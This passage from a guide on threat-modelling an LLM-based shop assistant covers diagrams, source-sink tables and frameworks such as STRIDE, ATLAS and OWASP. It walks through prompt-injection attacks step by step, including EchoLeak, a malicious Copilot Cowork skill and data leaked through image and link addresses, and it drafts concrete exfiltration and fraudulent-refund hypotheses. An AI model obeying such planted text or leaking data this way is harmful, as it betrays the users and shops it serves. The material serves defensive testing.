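What a diagram needs to show depends partly on how the company gets its model. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between companies that train a model, those that run a downloaded one, and those that call someone else's over the internet. The shop is in the last group. The published diagrams cover different arrangements, so each omits something that another shows.

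AI Village's *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, from 2023, is the oldest and simplest. It has four elements: external sources of prompts, the model, server-side functions, and private data such as internal documents and vector databases (stores that a program can search by meaning). The first trust boundary lies between the outside sources and the model, and AI Village treats both the users' input and the model's output as untrusted, which is still good advice. On the shop's diagram, however, the forum would appear as an outside source, and its posts would appear again as private data once indexed. None of the four elements represents the indexer that moves the posts or the notes that the model writes for itself.

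The *AI Threats* chapter of No Starch Press' textbook *Practical AI Security* contains two more detailed diagrams. The first covers a user who reaches a model only through its API, the interface that other programs call. A browser sends a request to an endpoint, which checks the user's identity and permissions and then passes the request to a text generator or a search component. AI Village's four elements do not include that login step, which the shop's testers need when they check refunds. But this first diagram has no saved memory and no tools that act on the outside world, such as a refund tool.

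The second textbook diagram also shows how the model is built. Data flows from an ingestion service to a notebook where engineers train a model on images, and then through deployment to a live web server. The diagram includes engineers, administrators and third-party software libraries, and a boundary separates the low-trust experimental environment from the higher-trust live one. It would help a company that trains its own models find places where someone could alter the data or the finished model. It would help the shop less, because the shop can't see its supplier's training environment and the diagram doesn't include a prompt, retrieval or tool calls.

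Shostack's 2026 diagram shows a company that downloads a model's weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and runs the model itself. It includes the client, the product's front end, the model, the weights and the training. He marks the front end and the model as the region where his threat list applies, while ordinary security analysis still covers the whole system. That is a useful warning against examining only the AI parts, but the diagram contains no search index, tools or saved notes. It is meant to show where to use the list, so it would be unfair to judge it as a complete plan for testing an agent.

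Shostack also argues that data flow diagrams need no extension for language models or for MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to a model in a standard form. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* gives this view some support by using an ordinary data flow diagram to find the boundaries in a medical system. Jedrzejewski and colleagues think applications built on language models need new or adapted threat modelling methods, but they also use the ordinary diagram. The shop's table needs no new symbols either, but it does need labels for authorship and permissions, which a generic diagram can easily omit.

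### Outside content in a high-trust zone

The textbook divides its API diagram into three zones. The user's side has low trust, the API layer has medium trust, and the databases and model at the back have high trust. In the high-trust zone, according to No Starch Press, "we can reasonably assume the data is accurate", that the processes work as intended, and that only the right people and systems have access.

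This may be a reasonable starting point for the shop's payment database, but not for the search index, because the shop controls the index without controlling what goes into it. Even if the shop owns the server, encrypts the disk and allows only the indexer to write to it, the indexer will still copy whatever a stranger posts on the forum. Brauchler gives a similar case, in which a model summarises forum comments and an attacker's comment affects the summary that other users see.

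The chapter also gives evidence against its own label when it warns that attackers could poison data from external sources, and that a compromised update to the vector store's software could reach the live system through a trusted channel. The zones are part of an introductory exercise, but a beginner who relied on the label would leave out the route that the shop's outsider is most likely to try after email.

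Dehghantanha's version comes closer. He places the stores and indexing pipeline for a company's proprietary documents in the trusted base, and treats web pages, email and other outside content as hostile. That works when the two kinds of text have separate stores. The shop keeps both in one index, so its testers should either draw two stores within it or give the whole index the trust level of its least trusted author. They can then check whether the running application keeps the distinction. If the prompt builder receives a passage with no record of whether it came from staff or the forum, it can't treat the two differently.

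### Inferring the diagram from outside

A tester without design documents can draw a provisional version of the same diagram, starting with public documentation such as the shop's help pages, the connector's description, and any announcement that the assistant can now "remember" customers. These pages describe what the shop meant to build, or what it had built when someone last updated them.

Observed behaviour is better evidence. To find out whether forum posts reach the model, a tester can post a harmless invented fact about a kettle to the test forum, wait for the indexer to process it, and ask about that kettle in a new chat. If the answer includes the fact, the route exists. If it doesn't, the route may still exist, because the indexer may be slow or the search may have ranked other passages higher.

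To check whether the application has a separate memory store, the tester states an invented preference in one session and asks about it in the next. If the assistant recalls it, the application has stored something, but that may be only the old conversation. If the assistant still recalls the preference after the tester clears the conversation history, a separate store is more likely.

Errors can reveal parts that the user never sees. Brauchler describes an application that asks a model whether a joke is funny and shows the user only the verdict. If the model outputs anything other than the two permitted words, the server returns an error, which suggests that ordinary code checks the model's output. Even the permitted answers can leak hidden text if an attacker makes each one depend on a question about the prompt. Asking whether a letter falls in the first half of the alphabet, then halving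 the remaining range each time, identifies one of 26 letters in at most

$$\lceil \log_2 26 \rceil = 5$$

answers. A prompt of 300 letters would take up to 1,500 answers, which an attacker could collect with a script. Brauchler cautions that the model may invent some of them, and suggests repeating or rewording the questions to gain confidence. Repetition helps against random mistakes, but it won't expose a false answer that the model gives every time.

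The same problem arises if the tester asks the assistant what tools it has. Microsoft's red team often learned useful design details by asking, so it's worth asking, but the model can list a tool that doesn't exist or omit one that does. Shostack warns that language models make up plausible answers when asked to explain their earlier work, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about a model's account of its own mistakes. A list of tools differs because the model may be able to copy the descriptions from its context window, but the tester can't tell from outside whether it copied or invented them.

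Every guess should therefore look like a guess on the diagram. Dotted lines work well, with a record of the evidence and of what would settle the question:

| Part of the diagram | Evidence so far | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts reach the model | An invented fact from a test post appeared in an answer | Confirmed | Nothing more needed |
| The assistant saves notes | It recalled a preference in a new session | Likely | Clear the conversation history and repeat |
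| Staff approve large refunds | A public help page mentions it | Guess | Request a large refund on a test order |
| The assistant can send email | The model listed an email tool | Guess | A message arrives in a test mailbox |

The tester draws a solid line only when something other than the model's description of the system supports it, such as a delivered email, a payment record or the shop's code, and a dotted line otherwise. If an attack that depends on a dotted line fails, the tester should check that the connection exists before concluding that the application resisted the attack.

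### How diagrams go wrong

A tester who has the design documents faces a different risk, because they may copy a diagram without checking it. *ThreMoLIA* starts from design documents and requirements specifications, which makes sense before the application exists. Its designers plan to add monitoring data later, so that a new component leads to a new threat model. A tester who arrives after launch also needs to update the diagram to match the current system. If the shop added the connector last month, a drawing from the spring will be missing boundary 3.

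Data stores are easier to leave off the diagram than processes because they do nothing visible during a demonstration. The conversation log, for example, may hold customers' addresses long after the chat has ended, and staff or another program may read it later. Asking what data each process leaves behind, and who or what reads it next, can help find missing stores.

Some diagrams shrink the whole application to one box labelled "AI". Such a box would hide the parts listed in course slides from GWU: prompt assembly, retrieval, tools, memory, logs, policies and people. If the diagram shows only forum posts entering the box and refunds leaving it, the tester can't see where a check would belong. The shop might then try to make "the AI" safer when it needed a rule in the tool runner. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* reports that its testers regularly find AI applications with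 serious vulnerabilities that result from using classical design patterns. The company gives no counts and sells this kind of testing, but its account fits the problem with the single box.

Teams can now ask a model to draw the diagram, but models seem to be weak at marking trust boundaries. Shostack describes a student who called a generated diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries and the class had already discussed why they mattered. In *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, xvnpw found the assets and data flows from Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview completely valid but had doubts about how it drew boundaries between internal services. These are two anecdotes, and newer models may do better.

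The other difficulty is that people don't check the output. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI* describes a student who gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats in one run and 44 in another. Some students received more than 50 pages, and nobody wanted to review them. A generated diagram is easier to check than a long list, provided someone follows a real message through it. For the shop, a tester could take the log of one test refund and mark each arrow the message followed, noting who wrote the text at that point and whose permissions authorized the payment.

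## Listing the ways in and matching them to harmful actions

To turn the diagram into tests, the testers list the sources and sinks, then work out which sinks an attacker could reach from each source.

### Three questions about everything the model reads

Testers can start the list of sources with one complete context window from a test session, copied from the application's logs. For every stretch of text in it, including any labels the prompt builder added, they ask who can write it, when the model reads it, and in whose session. If they can't name the author, the diagram is missing something. They should also read the prompt builder's code, because one session won't include text that appears only when a tool fails or a customer attaches a file.

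| Source | Who can write it | When the model reads it | In whose session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | Anyone who opens a customer account | At once | The writer's own |
| Inbound email | Anyone who knows the shop's address | On arrival, or when staff ask about the inbox | One run on the shop's authority, or a staff member's |
| Forum posts | Anyone with a forum account | Whenever a question resembles the post | Any customer's or staff member's |
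| Help articles | Staff | Whenever a question resembles the article | Any customer's or staff member's |
| Tool descriptions | The connector supplier | At the start of every session | Everyone's |
| Saved notes | The model, perhaps repeating any of the above | At the start of later sessions | Possibly someone else's |

The session determines what the attacker's text can reach. A customer who types instructions into the chat starts with a customer's rights, but instructions planted in a forum post about a kettle can take effect while somebody else is logged in and that person's orders are accessible. The post may sit in the index for months before anyone asks about that kettle.

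One source can also contain text from both the site's owner and its visitors. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 plugins that website owners use to add a chatbot. Fifteen can collect text from the owner's web pages, and they took all visible text without separating the shop's product descriptions from customers' reviews. The researchers then randomly chose 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed reviews or comments on their product pages, and 13 of the chatbots revealed details from reviews when the researchers asked why a particular customer had complained.

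Asking that question is a useful way to confirm the route without planting anything on a stranger's website. The real number may be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. If the shop assistant read product pages like these, its list would need separate rows for the descriptions and the reviews.

### Channels that are easy to miss

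Chat history can give an attacker a way in when the visitor's browser stores it. A model doesn't retain earlier messages, so the application has to supply the earlier conversation each time. In eight of the 17 plugins, the browser sent this history with each new message and the plugin didn't check that it was genuine, so a visitor could rewrite the chatbot's earlier answers. In seven of the eight, a visitor could also add messages in the system role, which the model treats as the developers' own. Kaya and colleagues found that forged histories made attempts to get unintended behaviour three to eight times as successful. The developer of the most popular plugin has since fixed the problem. A tester can check for it by changing the history in a test request, and developers can fix it by keeping the history on the server.

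The user may not have written the latest message either. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page, which took a query from the web address and ran it as a prompt. Anyone who persuaded an employee to click a link could run their own prompt in that employee's session. If the shop emailed its customers links that opened the chat and submitted a question, an attacker could send similar links, and a chat message could then affect someone other than its writer.

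Files contain more text than people see when they open them. A customer who sends a photo of a broken kettle chooses the filename and can edit the caption and other metadata. The mail handler may pass these to the model so that it can refer to the attachment. If the model reads images, it also receives any writing in the photo. A 2025 attack on the workplace app Notion used instructions written in a PDF as white text on a white background.

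Tool descriptions can change after the shop has approved them. Tool results arrive after any check on the customer's message, and may contain text from outsiders even when the tool belongs to the shop. For example, an order lookup could return a delivery note that a customer typed at checkout. The shop assistant's lookup leaves such notes out, so they are not in the table, but testers should confirm this by looking at a real result.

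Saved memory belongs on both lists, as a sink when the model writes a note and as a source when a later session reads it. After each test, testers should read the stored notes directly, because the assistant's account of what it saved may be wrong.

### Loud sinks and quiet ones

The testers find the obvious sinks, such as refunds and outgoing email, in the tool list. They find others by tracing the model's output through the application to every place it ends up. For each sink, they record what it changes, who receives the result, and whether a person or another system must approve the action.

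A displayed image is a sink because the browser has to request it from a server, and the web address in that request can include extra text. If the model writes an image address that contains a customer's postcode, the browser sends the postcode to the server, and the server's owner can read it in the log. The customer doesn't click anything and may see only a broken image. A link can carry the same information, but the customer has to click it.

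Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the possible ways to send data out "almost limitless" (the trifecta is a dangerous combination of properties, covered below). Some tools that can send data out appear only to read it. Notion's search tool accepted whole web addresses, so the PDF attack could use a search to send a client list to an outside server. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, also describes a vulnerability that Ayush Paul found in Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool refused addresses that the model had composed but followed links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet, and the order in which Claude visited the pages spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

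A sink can also act before a safeguard does. In SearchLeak, Copilot made images harmless once its reply was complete, but the browser requested them while the reply was still appearing. Testers need to watch the network traffic as well as inspect the finished page, because the page alone would show nothing wrong.

### An attack needs both

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how the company applies source-sink analysis, an older method from software security, to ChatGPT. An attack needs both a source (a way in) and a sink (a harmful action the system can take). If the shop assistant read hostile email but could only draft replies for staff to check, an attacker might mislead the staff but could not take money directly. If it could pay refunds but read only forms completed by staff, an outsider could not steer it, though the assistant could still make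 mistakes.

OpenAI says the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. One 2025 attack email, reported by outside researchers, looked like a colleague following up on a meeting and succeeded in half of the tests that used one particular user request. To catch such an email, a filter has to do something close to detecting a lie, often without enough context. OpenAI therefore also limits what a deceived agent can do, just as an employer who expects some customers to lie about refunds uses ordinary software to cap how much a customer service worker can pay out.

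For ChatGPT, one such limit is a check called Safe Url. When it finds information from the conversation in an outgoing web request, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. The check works at the sink, so the developers don't have to foresee the source. It would not stop a fraudulent refund, which can go through without any information leaving the shop. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it gives no figures.

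Content from the source also has to reach a session where the sink is available. Hostile email is much less dangerous if no session that reads email has the refund tool. But a note can carry the email's instructions into a later session that does have the tool, so testers should check what passes between sessions before they rule out a pair.

### From 24 pairs to three hypotheses

The shop assistant has all its tools in every session, so each of the six sources could in principle reach each of the four sinks, which makes 24 pairs. The test plan covers two attackers, the customer and the outsider. Between them they can write to chat, email, the forum and, if they get the assistant to save something, the notes. They can't write to help articles or tool descriptions, which leaves 16 pairs. Chat text acts only in the writer's own session, so an attacker's text can act in someone else's session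 in 12 of those pairs.

The numbers in the table show the order in which the shop's testers might try those 12:

| Source | Refunds | Outgoing email | Links and images | Writes to notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | Own session | Own session | Own session | Own session |
| Inbound email | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Forum posts | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Help articles | Insider only | Insider only | Insider only | Insider only |
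| Tool descriptions | Supplier only | Supplier only | Supplier only | Supplier only |
| Saved notes | 10 | 8 | 9 | 12 |

This order is a judgement about where to look first, and another team could reasonably change it. It favours pairs that give the attacker something valuable in few steps. An outsider who emails the shop may get stolen data back in the reply, without waiting for a customer to act. A forum post has no effect until a question brings it up, but it can then reach many customers, and an image request needs no tool that developers might have restricted. A refund obtained by email takes the shop's money directly, though the shop has probably protected its payments better than its images.

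Forum posts are a poor route to refunds because the money would normally go to the logged-in customer, who is usually not the author of the post. The saved notes rank low because the attacker must first get a note written. If the testers can do that through an email or a forum post, they should move the whole row up, since one note may affect many later sessions.

Each pair becomes an attack hypothesis once the testers write it as a statement that a test could support or contradict. The top three are:

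1. An outsider who emails the shop can make the assistant look up another customer's order and send the home address to an outside mailbox.
2. An outsider who posts on the forum can make the assistant, while it is helping a different customer, display an image whose web address contains that customer's home address.
3. A customer who emails the shop can make the assistant pay a refund on an order that the written policy excludes.

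The testers have already agreed with the shop what would count as proof of each harmful action. A single failed attempt proves little, because a model may respond differently to the same text next time. Testers should record how far each attempt got. If the assistant looked up the order but never sent the email, the outsider's text still made it use the shop's authority.

Setting chat aside leaves out the simplest fraud, in which a customer talks the assistant into a refund entirely within their own session. The shop should test the pairing of chat and refunds separately, especially if the browser supplies the chat history. Testers will also need chat when they reach the notes row, because it is the easiest place to plant a note.

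Good behaviour in the chat is also weak evidence that the tools are safe. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, strict system prompts effectively stopped attackers from giving a chatbot unrelated tasks, such as writing code. The same prompts gave limited protection against attackers who wanted the chatbot to call one of its tools with details they supplied.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

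An attack needs more than a source and a sink. If an email makes the assistant send a reply, the harm depends partly on what the assistant could read before it replied. Willison's lethal trifecta accounts for this by combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from a system that has all three, so he advises removing one. External communication is usually the easiest to remove. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, limits outbound requests for this reason, though a hostile page can still make its answers wrong.

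The shop assistant has all three properties of the trifecta, and both hypotheses about a stolen address fit it. The refund attack doesn't, because the customer supplies the order number, the assistant calls the refund tool, and the shop loses money without revealing anyone's private data. The attack would still work if the shop cut off every route by which data could leave.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions. It lists three properties:

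- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. The shop could remove A by having the assistant read email only from trusted senders. It could remove B by keeping order records and payments out of any session that reads a stranger's email. It could remove C by having the assistant only write drafts and propose refunds for staff to approve.

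Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because it covered more than data theft, but he objected that Meta's diagram marked every combination of two properties as "safe". He pointed out that one of these, untrusted input with the power to change things, can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B could change only things that don't matter much. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

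On Ayzenberg's reading, the rule covers the refund, provided the testers classify the payment system as sensitive. A team that thinks B means only "private data" could easily miss this and approve an agent that reads email from strangers and pays out money.

| Attack on the shop assistant | Source-sink analysis | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email gets a customer's address sent out | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
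| An email gets an unauthorised refund paid | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if payments count as a sensitive system |
| A forum post leaves a note that triggers a refund later | Catches it if notes are on both lists | Misses it | May miss it if the team judges each session alone |
| A forum post makes the assistant give a customer false advice | Catches it only if replies count as a sink | Misses it | Misses it |

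The note is the hardest case for the Rule of Two. Meta applies the limit to a session and describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. Suppose the shop let one session read forum posts and save notes, with no access to orders or payments. A later session could read the notes and pay refunds but see no outside text. If the team trusted the notes, each session would have only two of the three properties, but a stranger's instruction could still pass from the forum through a note to the refund tool. The later session does not start fresh because it reads the notes, so the testers should count it as having property A whenever a note could contain a stranger's words.

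The rule's exception for supervised agents depends on careful supervision, and Meta itself warns that users may approve requests blindly. Willison reports an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid developers each saw one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says its automatic checker would have blocked 89% of these actions. Anthropic was testing its own product, and approving refunds at the shop is a different job, but the result is another reason to include the approval screen in the test.

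Some recent results suggest that restrictions like these may become less necessary. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack three of its models in the same coding tool, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Willison would like independent confirmation, and he doubts that the checker could stop an attack hidden in a malicious software package. In an October 2025 study he discusses, researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. That study tested older defences, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's result. But the shop assistant uses a different product, so the coding tool's result gives its testers no basis for removing the email-to-refund route from their list.

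### EchoLeak from source to sink

EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot mentioned earlier, shows how much can lie between a source and a sink. Its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the account of Aim Labs, the team that found it. The attack crossed four boundaries:

1. An outsider's email entered an employee's mailbox. Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injection, but it missed the email, which read like a request to a human recipient.
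2. When the employee asked Copilot a question, retrieval copied the email into the context window beside internal documents. The researchers had covered many office topics in one long email to make this more likely.
3. The model followed the email and put private details from the context window into the web address of an image. Text from outside the company had now used data from inside it.
4. The employee's browser requested the image. A filter should have removed the address but didn't recognise the way it was written. The page also restricted images to approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker's server.

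The source was inbound email and the sink was a displayed image, the pair the shop's testers ranked fifth. "Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, but they still had to ask Copilot something that brought the email up. A shop employee who asks the assistant to summarise the inbox would give an attacker the same opportunity.

Each boundary also suggests a test. For the last one, the shop's testers would check whether any approved image site can fetch other addresses, and whether the shop still controls every site on the list. Salesforce once left an expired domain on such a list, and researchers who registered it received customer data from the company's AI agent.

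Accounts differ on whether Copilot's customers could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have done so, but Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* mentions that companies could configure Copilot to ignore external email. If that setting worked as described, it would have removed the source, but customers would have lost a useful feature.

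Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the first working demonstration to January 2025 and Microsoft's fix to May, a month before the public announcement. They also report that Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. They call it the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from a production system. Whether it was the first depends on the definition, because Willison lists reports of similar leaks from ChatGPT, Google Bard and other products going back to April 2023. Ravia claims more narrowly that it was the first such attack on a major AI application that didn't require the victim to do anything in particular.

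### A message to oneself

In May 2026, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that works with a user's files, email and chat messages. The attack, described in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, started with a "skill", a file of instructions that a user can download and add to the agent. The source was a stranger's file that the user had chosen to trust, and five of its 81 lines were malicious.

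When the user asked for a summary of the week's work, the agent read the skill and accessed the user's stored files. It obtained download links that would work for anyone who had them, then sent the user a Teams message with those links in its image addresses. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images and so sent the links to the attacker's server.

Microsoft wrote in its documentation that the agent asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a message, but in practice it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. That exception probably seemed harmless, since people can already read their own files, but the data leaked when Teams displayed the message. The attack worked in all five attempts, which is too few to estimate a success rate but enough to show that it wasn't a fluke. PromptArmor sells monitoring for this kind of risk.

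The shop's testers would leave a similar gap if they tested outgoing email only with outside recipients. They should also have the assistant send a summary to a staff member's own inbox, open it in the staff's mail program, and watch for requests to servers outside the shop.

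## Using threat lists and attack stages to find what was missed

The source-sink table contains only the routes that the shop's testers noticed, and it covers only the harm an attacker does by steering the model. If the testers left a data store off the diagram, they probably left it out of the table too. For a second pass, they can use a published list of questions, which other people wrote after studying other systems and which may cover something the testers never thought to draw.

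The seven published methods have different starting points, and few teams need all of them. STRIDE and PHANTOM-B are short sets of questions about the parts of a system. MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists are catalogues of known attacks and risks. MAESTRO divides a system into layers, the AI Kill Chain divides an attack into stages, and an attack tree works backwards from one harmful result.

### STRIDE

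Software teams have used STRIDE for more than 25 years, according to Shostack. Each letter stands for a threat:

- **Spoofing:** pretending to be another person or component.
- **Tampering:** changing data or code without permission.
- **Repudiation:** denying an action when nobody can prove who was responsible.
- **Information disclosure:** revealing data to someone who has no right to it.
- **Denial of service:** making a system unavailable, or too slow or costly to run.
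- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining powers that one should not have.

A tester takes one part of the diagram at a time and asks how each threat could occur there. The table shows this for a process, a store and a flow in the shop assistant.

| Threat | Tool runner (process) | Saved notes (store) | Email on its way to the prompt builder (flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A refund request names a customer other than the one who logged in | A note imitates the developers' instructions | A stranger forges a customer's address as the sender |
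| Tampering | Someone changes the amount after the policy check and before the payment | A customer gets the assistant to rewrite an existing note | An email imitates the marker that ends it, so the rest looks like other text |
| Repudiation | The log shows that the assistant paid, but not whose text led to it | Nobody can tell which session produced a note | The shop keeps a summary and deletes the original |
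| Information disclosure | An order lookup returns the full record when the model needed only the delivery date | One customer's note appears in another's session | The mail handler adds earlier messages that belong to someone else |
| Denial of service | Repeated requests use up the payment provider's daily limit | Junk notes crowd useful text out of the context window | Thousands of long emails run up the model bill |
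| Elevation of privilege | A stranger's email leads to a payment on the shop's authority | A note from a customer's session takes effect in a staff member's | An email gains the authority of the system prompt |

The last row mostly repeats what the testers already knew. Repudiation and denial of service are more useful because the source-sink table didn't cover either. If the log records only that the assistant paid a refund, the shop can't tell whether the customer asked for it or a hostile email caused it. After any successful attack, the testers can give the logs to a colleague who was not involved and ask which text led to the payment.

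The flood of emails harms the shop without reaching any of the four sinks, because the shop pays for everything the model reads. OWASP calls this kind of problem "unbounded consumption" and moved it from tenth to sixth place in its 2026 list, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. To demonstrate it, the testers can send 20 messages instead of thousands, work out the cost of each, and check whether anything would have stopped the next one.

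STRIDE is less helpful for problems that come from the model itself. A forum post can mislead the model even if its author was allowed to post it and changed nothing else. An experienced tester might find that attack under elevation of privilege, but a beginner looking for tampering could easily miss it. None of the six threat categories prompts a tester to ask what happens when the assistant invents a refund rule.

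### PHANTOM-B

Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 for use alongside STRIDE on the parts of a system that contain a language model. The name is an acronym for eight threats. He wrote it for companies that use models, so it doesn't cover training them. It also doesn't include defences.

| Prompt | A question for the shop | Attacker or accident |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Whose text could redirect the assistant? | Attacker |
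| Hallucination | What happens if the assistant invents a refund rule? | Accident |
| Anthropomorphization | Does the shop expect the model to obey a rule as an employee would? | Accident |
| Non-explainability | Can the shop show why one claim failed and a similar one succeeded? | Accident |
| Training issues | What if the training data contained errors or planted text? | Either |
| Over-reliance | Which refunds go out without anyone checking them? | Accident |
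| Missing security engineering | Has anyone tested the login and the mail handler? | Either |
| Biases | Does the assistant believe some customers' claims more readily than others'? | Accident |

The last column is partly an inference. Shostack separates deliberate from accidental causes only for training data, and describes bias as arising naturally or by accident. The distinction also weakens once an attacker notices an accidental failure. For example, if the assistant sometimes invents a generous refund rule, a dishonest customer can keep asking until it does, without using injection.

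The prompts on anthropomorphization and over-reliance are easy to confuse. Anthropomorphization means treating the model as if it had human intentions or a conscience, while over-reliance means accepting its output because checking would take time or money. A shop manager who knows the model is a program could still let it pay refunds unchecked.

Shostack regards a successful prompt injection as a sign that other controls are missing. In his hypothetical example, someone adds a story to an expense claim about a grandmother who found it wiser to approve expenses that broke the rules. If the model is the only control, the claim goes through. A tester who gets the shop assistant to accept a similar story should therefore also report what should have blocked the payment afterwards.

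He cites research on training data which found that roughly 250 planted documents could change a model's behaviour across a wide range of model sizes. The shop can account for this risk only when it chooses a model. He also asks whether the team controls what data the model can access and where that data could end up, a question that has no letter in the acronym. The shop's testers should keep it because both of their hypotheses about stolen addresses depend on the answer.

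A table in Shostack's paper compares his tool, PHANTOM-B, with others. He rates PHANTOM-B low for effort to learn, effort to use and detail, and ATLAS high for all three. He considers OWASP's list for language models easy to learn and detailed, but says its threats are not very distinct, because leaks of sensitive information and leaks of the system prompt are both cases of STRIDE's information disclosure. He rates Google's SAIF, a security framework for AI, as more detailed than PHANTOM-B and just as easy to use, though it takes longer to learn. These ratings are his own judgement, and he reports no trial in which people used the tools.

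### ATLAS and how to test one of its entries

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes the parts of ATLAS. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Sub-techniques are variations of a technique, mitigations are defences, and case studies show techniques in real attacks.

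ATLAS entries describe attacks in general, so a tester has to turn them into hypotheses about a specific application. For example, the ATLAS tactic "credential access" means stealing passwords or keys. The shop's testers would look for credentials in their diagram and find the key that lets the assistant use the connector. They would then choose an attacker and a source to form the hypothesis that an outsider who emails the shop can make the assistant send the connector's key to an outside mailbox. As with the invented address, they would plant a fake key and see whether it arrives in a test mailbox.

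The testers had not thought of this hypothesis, even though its source and sink were already in the table, because the key was missing from the shop's list of assets. The test is unnecessary if ordinary code adds the key after the model has requested the tool, because the key then never enters the context window and the model can't reveal it.

MITRE also grades techniques by the evidence behind them. For instance, "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A team with little time could start with the techniques that have stronger evidence. But a low grade may only mean that a technique is new, so it isn't a good reason to ignore one that closely fits the shop's design.

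The ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 66 techniques, and Vectra AI counts 84 in version 5.1.0, released that November. Vectra AI also lists a version 5.4.0 from February 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports further updates in April and a move to monthly releases. Testers should take the current version from the ATLAS site when they start and write its number in their report, so that readers can later tell whether a missing technique was skipped or hadn't been added yet.

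MITRE's researchers have begun to turn some entries into tests a team can run. Their first scenarios include prompt injection against a company's chatbot, with scripts that work with different models. These should save setup time, but the shop would still have to add its own sources and sinks.

### The two OWASP lists

OWASP has one list for applications built on language models and another for agents. The current edition of the first dates from August 2026, and that of the second from December 2025, although its title says 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order of the first list, and Giskard (2025), a company that sells AI testing, gives the order of the agent list.

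| Place | Language model applications | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
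| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

According to Giskard, each entry in the agent list includes examples, attack scenarios, ways to prevent the problem and references. The scenarios are the easiest starting point for a test. For example, "Human-agent trust exploitation" concerns people who trust an agent's output too readily. At the shop, those people are the staff who approve large refunds. The testers could write, "A customer who emails the shop can make the assistant describe an excluded claim as eligible on the approval screen, so that staff approve it."

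To test whether the screen is the cause, they could show one group of staff only the assistant's summary and another group both the summary and the original email. If only the first group approves the claim, the shop should change the screen. If both groups approve it, the staff may not know the policy.

The order of the lists is less useful than their contents. A community vote counts for 75% of the 2026 ranking of language model risks and incident data for 25%, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. In OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert opinion and the incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency, giving an AI system more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

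That is a good reason to ask whether the shop assistant needs every tool it has in every session. But an industry-wide ranking can't show where the shop's own weaknesses are. Improper output handling, which occurs when another program acts on a model's output without checking it, comes last on the list. The shop's second hypothesis depends on this weakness, because the chat page loads any image address the model writes. A team that tested only the top three would probably not test for it.

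The same number can also refer to different risks in different years' lists. LLM07 refers to insecure plugins in the No Starch Press textbook and leaked system prompts in Shostack's paper, and misinformation is now seventh. A finding should include the name of the risk and the year of the list, or a developer may look up the wrong advice.

### MAESTRO

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, created MAESTRO for systems in which several agents work together or compete. No Starch Press describes its seven layers:

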